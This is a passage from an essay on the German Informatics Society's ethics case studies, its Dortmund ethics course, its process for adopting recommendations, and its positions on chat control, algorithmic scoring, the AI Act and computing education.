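In December 2025 Kurz and Weber-Wulff returned to the problem in "Vibe-Prüfung" (vibe check). Vibe coding means describing the desired software to an AI in ordinary language instead of writing the code by hand. Class wrote in her summary of the case for the division that the tools produce code quickly, but somebody still has to watch its quality, and responsibility for this can shift within a team. Coding tools have become much better since André's story appeared, and a current one might well have separated his data properly. That makes it harder to settle who checks the code, because people get out of the habit of checking work that is usually right. A team can avoid some of this problem by naming, before work starts, the person who must understand the code and can refuse to release it.

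Obert and Stefan Ullrich's July 2025 case is titled "KI checkt KI checkt KI" (AI checks AI checks AI). Using one AI system to check another is an obvious remedy when a team generates more code than it can read, and the second system may well find the first one's faults. But systems with similar training can miss the same faults. Adding another system also does not make anyone answerable for the result, and somebody still has to decide when the checks are good enough.

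"Ein Bild lügt mehr als tausend Worte" (a picture lies more than a thousand words), by Carsten Trinitis and Ullrich, followed in March 2026. The column was already concerned with deceptive images in February 2021, when it dealt with data, graphics and truth, well before AI could generate convincing photographs from a text prompt. The five cases counted above exclude this one because its title does not mention AI.

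The most recent case in the blog's list is "Gut gemeint" (well meant) from July 2026, by Christina Class and Gudrun Schiedermeier. In *inf14 ist veröffentlicht mit neuem Gewissensbits und weiteren Beiträgen*, Class explains that finding and closing security holes early sounds responsible, but customer data and source code end up in external AI systems without anyone having been asked. The check itself causes the harm, which complicates the advice to check more. According to Krempl, the federal IT centre avoids the problem by running language models for sensitive data in its own data centres, with no connection to the internet. A small firm may find that too expensive, and then somebody has to decide whether the customer would accept the risk, which they could find out by asking the customer.

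### What the Dortmund course can show

The best-documented teaching in this tradition is Kunau and Kienle's course in Dortmund, which had run for seven semesters when they described it in 2022. They combine active participation with current topics that also appeal to students emotionally, and they connect the material to other courses. Students are meant to develop their own ethos on technology design.

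Kunau and Kienle evaluated the course qualitatively and report that students like its form and content, and that the students' contributions show they reach the learning objectives. The course has run for seven semesters, which suggests that a computing faculty can fit such a course into an ordinary degree.

The evaluation cannot show that the course changes what graduates do. Students know what their teachers hope to hear, and someone who argues well in class may still keep quiet in André's position. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much the students would have learned from their other courses or from growing older. The results also apply to a whole course based on the guidelines, so they are weak evidence for the effect of discussing cases. A stronger test would randomly assign some students to discuss cases and others to only read the guidelines. Months later, researchers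 could give both groups a practical task with a hidden defect and count how many students in each group reported it.

### The case for giving no answers

Critics can object that invented cases without solutions teach people to see every side of a problem but not to reach a decision, and that decisions at work have deadlines. In their introduction, Class and colleagues imagine Ceyda, who leads a development team and must decide whether to release an immature version of a prestigious product after a shortened test phase. She may not have three quarters of an hour to work out what the case is about.

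Part of the group's reply is that people have too little practice in discussing such questions, so Ceyda would be better off if she had argued about a similar release before her own was due. Coy, speaking as a teacher, complains that many of Plato's dialogues are not really dialogues, because the young pupil ends up admitting that Socrates is right. A printed solution would invite students to play the pupil's part and guess what the authors want. Participants are also supposed to sum up and agree on what to do, not just list considerations.

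This answers the objection only if participants reach a decision. The published cases end with questions, often eight or more, and a seminar can easily run out of time before anyone commits to one course of action. The questions are also less open than they look. Class and colleagues, for example, ask what readers think of Verena "humiliating" André, a word that already implies she was wrong.

The group is right to leave the answer open in a dispute like the "Killbot" one, where thoughtful people start from different values. André's case is less balanced, and few experienced developers would defend delivering a forecast without a proper test. The group could say so without becoming an authority on everything. It could also publish records of how two or three real groups discussed a case, what each decided and what they still disagreed about, so that readers can see how people move from doubt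 to a decision.

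## How the division and the group bear on GI's positions on privacy, algorithms and AI

GI's main public positions on message scanning, automated decisions and AI came from other specialist units, the Presidium's working groups, or GI's president and office. None is documented as the division's work. The division has passed several of them on to its members, and some of its officers write about AI under their own names. The ethics group influences GI's positions mostly indirectly, through the Ethical Guidelines.

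### How a text becomes a GI recommendation

The Gesellschaft für Informatik's *GI-Präsidiumssitzung am 29./30. Januar 2026 in Bensberg* (2026) records that the Presidium approved a timetable for adopting recommendations, with one abstention. The society's *Prozess zur Verabschiedung von GI-Empfehlungen* describes the steps.

A division or specialist group normally proposes the text. It appoints an editorial team and discusses the draft with experts and the other GI units concerned, which can take up to two years. Once the unit approves the draft, it asks the Presidium to adopt it.

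| Time before the Presidium meets | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 weeks | The unit submits its draft with an explanation. Presidium members have four weeks to comment, request changes or enter a "serious reservation". |
| 6 weeks | Interested Presidium members discuss the draft with the editorial team by video. |
| 4 weeks | The editorial team receives the comments, discusses them and makes any changes. |
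| 2 weeks | The unit submits the revised draft with the changes marked. |
| At the meeting | The Presidium makes editorial changes at most and decides whether to adopt the text. |

A single Presidium member can enter a serious reservation but must explain it. The unit may then have to revise the text substantially. If the unit can resolve the problem quickly, the Presidium can still decide at the same meeting. Otherwise, it takes up the text at its next meeting or votes by circulation. A reservation can delay a recommendation, but it is not a veto. Another division cannot enter a reservation as a unit, so it has to influence the draft during the consultation or find a Presidium member who shares its objection.

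This pace suits detailed professional texts. Examples are the standards for computing lessons in lower secondary schools and the recommendations for business informatics degrees, which the Presidium adopted unanimously, according to the Gesellschaft für Informatik's *GI-Präsidiumssitzung am 30./31. Januar 2025 in Siegburg* (2025). Two years is too long for a protest against a law that is about to be voted on, and GI has usually protested through press releases and open letters in such cases.

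The Presidium's working groups are meant for tasks that no other unit is handling yet. Any ordinary member of GI can take part, and groups founded from 2026 onwards may last at most three years. Members of the division have joined such groups. When Peter Bittner, who had long helped lead the division, died in December 2023, the division recalled in a notice circulated by Class (2024) that he was a founding member of the Presidium's working group on responsibility, which discussed the Ethical Guidelines.

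### Who speaks for whom

A recommendation adopted by the Presidium is GI's position. A statement by a division, specialist group or working group is that unit's position. A signed article represents only its authors' views, even if one of them is a division's speaker.

Outsiders easily miss these differences. The Gesellschaft für Informatik's *Social Media Leitlinie* (2016) says many readers are likely to take any post connected with GI as a statement by the association, and asks members to mark private opinions as such.

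A 2023 open letter from GI's student group at Paderborn University shows how a unit can make clear whom it speaks for. In *Offener Brief an die Mitglieder der Ausschüsse LIBE und IMCO*, the students addressed members of two European Parliament committees about chat control. They wrote as representatives of their own group and as committed citizens, so readers could tell that the letter was not a decision of the Presidium.

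### Chat control

"Chat control" refers to a power in a draft EU law against child sexual abuse. Authorities could order services such as WhatsApp or Signal to automatically search all communication for depictions of sexual violence and report what they find, according to the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2025).

The Presidium's working group on data protection and IT security objected while the European Commission was still preparing the law. In the German Informatics Society's *Against surveillance of digital communications in Europe*, the group's speaker, Hartmut Pohl, explained that end-to-end encryption allows only the sender and the recipient to read a message. A provider that has to check the content therefore needs either a back door or software that searches users' devices, known as client-side scanning. Pohl likened client-side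 scanning to state spyware that searches everything stored on a device, and considered both methods incompatible with the EU Charter. He agreed that the police should use every available means of investigation against child abuse.

Pohl's comparison goes further than the technology requires, because a scanner could be limited to pictures that someone is about to send. But even a narrow scanner reads private material before it is encrypted, and whoever controls the scanner can later make it look for other things. GI's members promise to promote the right to the confidentiality and integrity of IT systems, which is meant to prevent this kind of intrusion.

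In March 2022, at GI's initiative, CEPIS, the umbrella organisation of Europe's informatics societies, published an open letter, *A right to secure communication and effective encryption for Europe* (2022). The signatories wrote that democratic debate, business and digital administration depend on confidential communication. They demanded an unrestricted right to strong encryption for citizens, companies and institutions, according to the GI announcement that Class (2022) forwarded to the division in *Europäische Initiative fordert Recht auf Verschlüsselung*.

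Seven months later GI joined a sharper protest, Digitalcourage's *Chatkontrolle STOPPEN!* (2022). GI was one of the 23 first signatories, along with the Chaos Computer Club, the abuse survivors' association MOGiS, and FIfF, which had parted ways with GI over political engagement in 1984. The signatories expected error-prone AI to report countless legal messages, which would put innocent people under suspicion and tie up investigators. They added that victims of abuse need confidential channels to seek help. They wanted targeted measures and money for prevention and victim protection instead of scanning.

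GI issued another warning on 18 September 2023, before an expected decision by the Council, in which the EU's member governments vote. On 7 October 2025, a week before the next planned decision, it called on the German government to reject a Danish compromise draft. Under the draft, software would have scanned messages on users' devices before and after encryption. Christine Regitz, then GI's president, called this a built-in back door, and Federrath warned that it would enable cyberattacks. GI wanted platforms to report and delete abuse material quickly and favoured targeted measures for investigation and prevention. In *EU Chatkontrolle*, Class (2025) sent the division GI's press release and appealed to it to consider the Campact petition.

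In its release, GI did not credit the division or the ethics group with any part in this. The contact it gave was a cybersecurity policy specialist at its Berlin office. The division did add Class's appeal, which linked GI's position to something members could do that day.

heise online's *Cybersecurity Experts* reports that the member states later agreed on a version in which scanning stays voluntary. This removed the compulsion GI had attacked, although leading security researchers also objected to permanent voluntary scanning. GI may have helped bring about the change, but nobody can isolate its effect, because almost 800 researchers from 37 countries had also signed a letter against the plan and several companies had announced they would leave the European market.

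The Parliament, the Council and the Commission were still negotiating the law in May 2026. heise online's *German data protectionists push for final end to chat control* dates the fourth round to 11 May. Shortly before that round, the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities (DSK, 2026) published figures on the scanning that companies already do. It reported that Microsoft searched more than 11.7 billion items worldwide in 2023, but that in Europe only 0.00007% of the communications examined led to a concrete suspicion. It also reported that some of the systems had error rates of up to 20%.

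The tiny percentage means that a scanner examines many private messages for each suspicion. It does not settle the dispute, because nearly all messages are harmless and a single hit may lead investigators to a child in danger. The error rate is a bigger problem for supporters of scanning, because every false report takes up investigators' time and can expose an innocent person.

### The social media guideline

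The 2016 social media guideline came from the same Presidium working group as the first protest against message scanning. It is the clearest example of another GI body using the Ethical Guidelines, because the working group drew its criteria for judging a platform partly from them and partly from the OECD's data protection principles.

By these criteria, a platform should collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose and encrypt it. People should be able to post under a pseudonym and read anonymously. The working group rejected any obligation to use real names. It also wanted platforms to give users an appropriate part in designing the service and its terms, a demand it took from the Ethical Guidelines.

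If a platform raises serious doubts, the working group suggests what it calls digital abstinence. People can either post only what the whole world may see, such as links to press releases, or take the stricter option of avoiding the platform altogether. Information about GI's activities must always reach members through a second channel, so that nobody has to join a social network to stay informed.

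The guideline gives developers and users more practical detail than the short articles of the Ethical Guidelines. A member can check, for example, whether a platform offers encryption or allows pseudonyms. But the guideline is advice, and its effect on members' behaviour is unknown. The ethics group has no documented role in the guideline.

### The 2018 study of algorithmic decisions

In 2018 a group of GI's lawyers and computer scientists completed a study for the Expert Council for Consumer Affairs, which advises Germany's ministry of justice and consumer protection. They examined automated decisions about consumers, such as whether someone gets a loan or how much an insurance policy costs. GI's *Verbraucher-Scoring in der digitalen Welt* describes two of the problems they faced.

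One problem is discrimination, for example when a program uses religion as a criterion in choosing staff. The other is whether a decision is correct, and how anyone could tell. Solving one does not solve the other. A lender's program might ignore every forbidden criterion and still misjudge an applicant, or it might predict repayments accurately by using information that the law does not allow.

The experts recommended that the state build up its own expertise in algorithmic decisions, which it would need to enforce transparency duties and introduce effective tests and audits. They proposed that a "digital agency", if one were created, advise decision-makers in companies, administration and politics and inform the public. They also called for more research across computing and law.

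This would support algorithmic accountability in a way the Ethical Guidelines cannot. A rejected borrower usually cannot examine the lender's program, and a conscientious developer at the firm may lack the power to change it. A public auditor with access to the program could help both, but would need legal powers to get that access.

The experts presented their study to the minister, Katarina Barley, and the council used some of the results in its own report on consumer scoring. This was a more direct way to reach the government than an open letter, but it doesn't show that the ministry followed the recommendations.

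According to the Gesellschaft für Informatik's *Experten*, the authors came from GI's legal informatics group, which belongs to the division for informatics in law and public administration. GI mentions no contribution from Informatics and Society or its ethics group, even though the subject is close to the centre of their work. A group with legal expertise was an obvious choice because the council had asked about the feasibility of an algorithm law.

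### The AI Act and the policy briefs

When the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, several GI units published their own papers. GI's AI division argued that the law should start from the "social mechanism", the interaction between people and the systems that act for them. Its chair, Ralf Möller, said in GI's *AI Section (FBKI) publishes statement on generative AI and the AI Act* that regulators should assess the social context in which people use a system. He said it seemed neither useful nor generally possible to limit a technology's performance or to regulate by a system's architecture.

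Much of the Act already regulates AI according to its context of use. For instance, it places strict duties on AI used to select job applicants, whatever the technology. For the most powerful general-purpose models, however, it also applies a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. Möller's objection has some merit here, because computation is a crude measure of danger. But people can use such a model in thousands of settings, and no authority can examine them all before its release. The threshold at least identifies which developers should test their models beforehand.

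The paper is the AI division's alone. No contribution from Informatics and Society is recorded, although Möller's demand to study the social context could easily have come from that division.

In 2026 GI's advice on AI was largely about infrastructure, software and teaching. *Stellungnahme zur Anhörung der Enquetekommission IV* (Gesellschaft für Informatik and Institut für Digitalisierung Aachen, 2026), a submission to a parliamentary inquiry in North Rhine-Westphalia, treats efficient use of AI infrastructure as equal in importance to its size. In July, *KI-basiertes Software-Engineering als Schlüsseltechnologie digitaler Souveränität* (Becker, Bodden and colleagues, 2026) presented AI-based programming as a key to Germany's digital independence. It reported that the share of AI-generated software in the United States had risen from 5% in 2022 to 29% in early 2025. Regitz was one of the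 paper's 12 authors, but neither of the division's two speakers was.

On 18 November 2026 GI published a brief on university teaching. Its starting point, as GI explains in *GI fordert stärkere Förderung der Hochschuldidaktik der Informatik*, is that a working program no longer shows what a student can do if AI may have written it. The ethics group had raised the same problem in its case about André's thesis.

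GI demands that training in teaching be a compulsory part of academic careers, and that good teaching count about as much as research in appointments and funding. It wants the federal and state governments to set up centres for computing education, and universities to create professorships in the subject. It also wants researchers to develop and test new forms of teaching and examination, especially for basic programming and problem-solving skills.

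This would be expensive because Germany has more than 250,000 computing students, and new professorships take years to fill, by which time AI tools will have changed again. Meanwhile, universities can ask students to explain their programs in person. That would have exposed André's difficulty, but it takes a lot of staff time. Jan Vahrenhold, who heads GI's division for computing education, was the brief's spokesman. GI's announcement doesn't mention any role for Informatics and Society or the ethics group, and it's too early to judge whether governments will act on the brief.

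### Autonomous weapons and members' articles

In late 2020, FIfF joined other organisations in demanding a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and opposed arming the drones that the German military was leasing. It is unclear whether GI as a whole has ever taken a position on autonomous weapons. The ethics group's "Killbot" case leaves the answer to its readers, so it does not show GI's position.

Karl Hans Bläsius's article in the December 2025 issue of *.inf* is evidence of a debate in GI's magazine and of his own view, but not of the division's. When announcing the issue, Class said that members of the women's group had written an article on digital violence, but did not say that Bläsius belonged to the division.

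"Nachhaltigkeit ist kein Add-on" (sustainability is not an add-on), the July 2026 article on AI and sustainability, has a much closer connection, since three of its four authors hold office in the division or its sustainability group. They say it is up to computer scientists to demand "sustainability by design", which according to Class involves far more than making data centres greener. A developer might, for instance, ask whether a task needs a large model at all.

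The fourth author, Ina Schieferdecker, joined GI's executive board in January 2026 and also co-wrote the July policy brief on AI-based programming. She worked on energy, a concern of the division, and on GI's case for technological independence in the same month. She is a personal link between the article and GI's leadership, but nothing shows that the article changed a GI position.

### Should a learned society take sides?

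GI's best argument for speaking out is its expertise. Members of parliament cannot easily tell whether a provider can scan encrypted messages without creating new weaknesses, and computer scientists can help them. Under the Ethical Guidelines, members should also help shape the law where they have the necessary knowledge. Staying silent can also lead members to organize elsewhere, if Coy is right that the Presidium's refusal to discuss ethics in the 1980s drove members to found FIfF.

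The argument from expertise applies to less of GI's statement of 26 February 2024 on democracy and openness. GI published the statement because groups hostile to democracy and the constitution were growing stronger in Germany. GI said that German computing could not have developed without researchers from abroad and that intolerance would drive talented people away, and it declared an unconditional commitment to democracy. Class, then the division's speaker, passed the statement on, but there is no record that the division drafted it.

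In the same text, GI says it has always been neutral towards the interests of individuals and groups in politics, business and society. The two claims are compatible if neutrality means not favouring one democratic party or company over another. GI kept to this by naming no party. Class was less reserved when she told the division her own political reasons for opposing chat control. A member or a division's officer can say such things more freely than GI, provided readers know who is speaking.

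Members could still object that they joined for conferences and professional contacts, and that GI should not use their fees for politics. An association of GI's size is bound to include people who support chat control or want GI to keep out of the matter. The social media guideline calls the diversity of opinion within GI a great asset. An open letter signed in GI's name cannot easily reflect that diversity, and it probably involves far fewer members than a recommendation that several units have discussed for two years.

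Computer scientists can explain how client-side scanning weakens the protection of messages, but they have no special authority to say how much privacy a society should give up to protect children. Someone could therefore accept everything GI's two speakers said about encryption in October 2025 and still want the law. The speakers combined the technical point with appeals to fundamental rights, the secrecy of letters and Europe's attractiveness for business.

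This is a good reason for GI to separate its technical findings from its value judgements, but a weak reason for it to stay silent. The preamble of the Ethical Guidelines commits members to human dignity and to confidential IT systems, so people who join can know that GI does not regard these matters as purely technical. That commitment clearly covers chat control, but not the case for new professorships in computing education, where GI is also asking for money for its own field.
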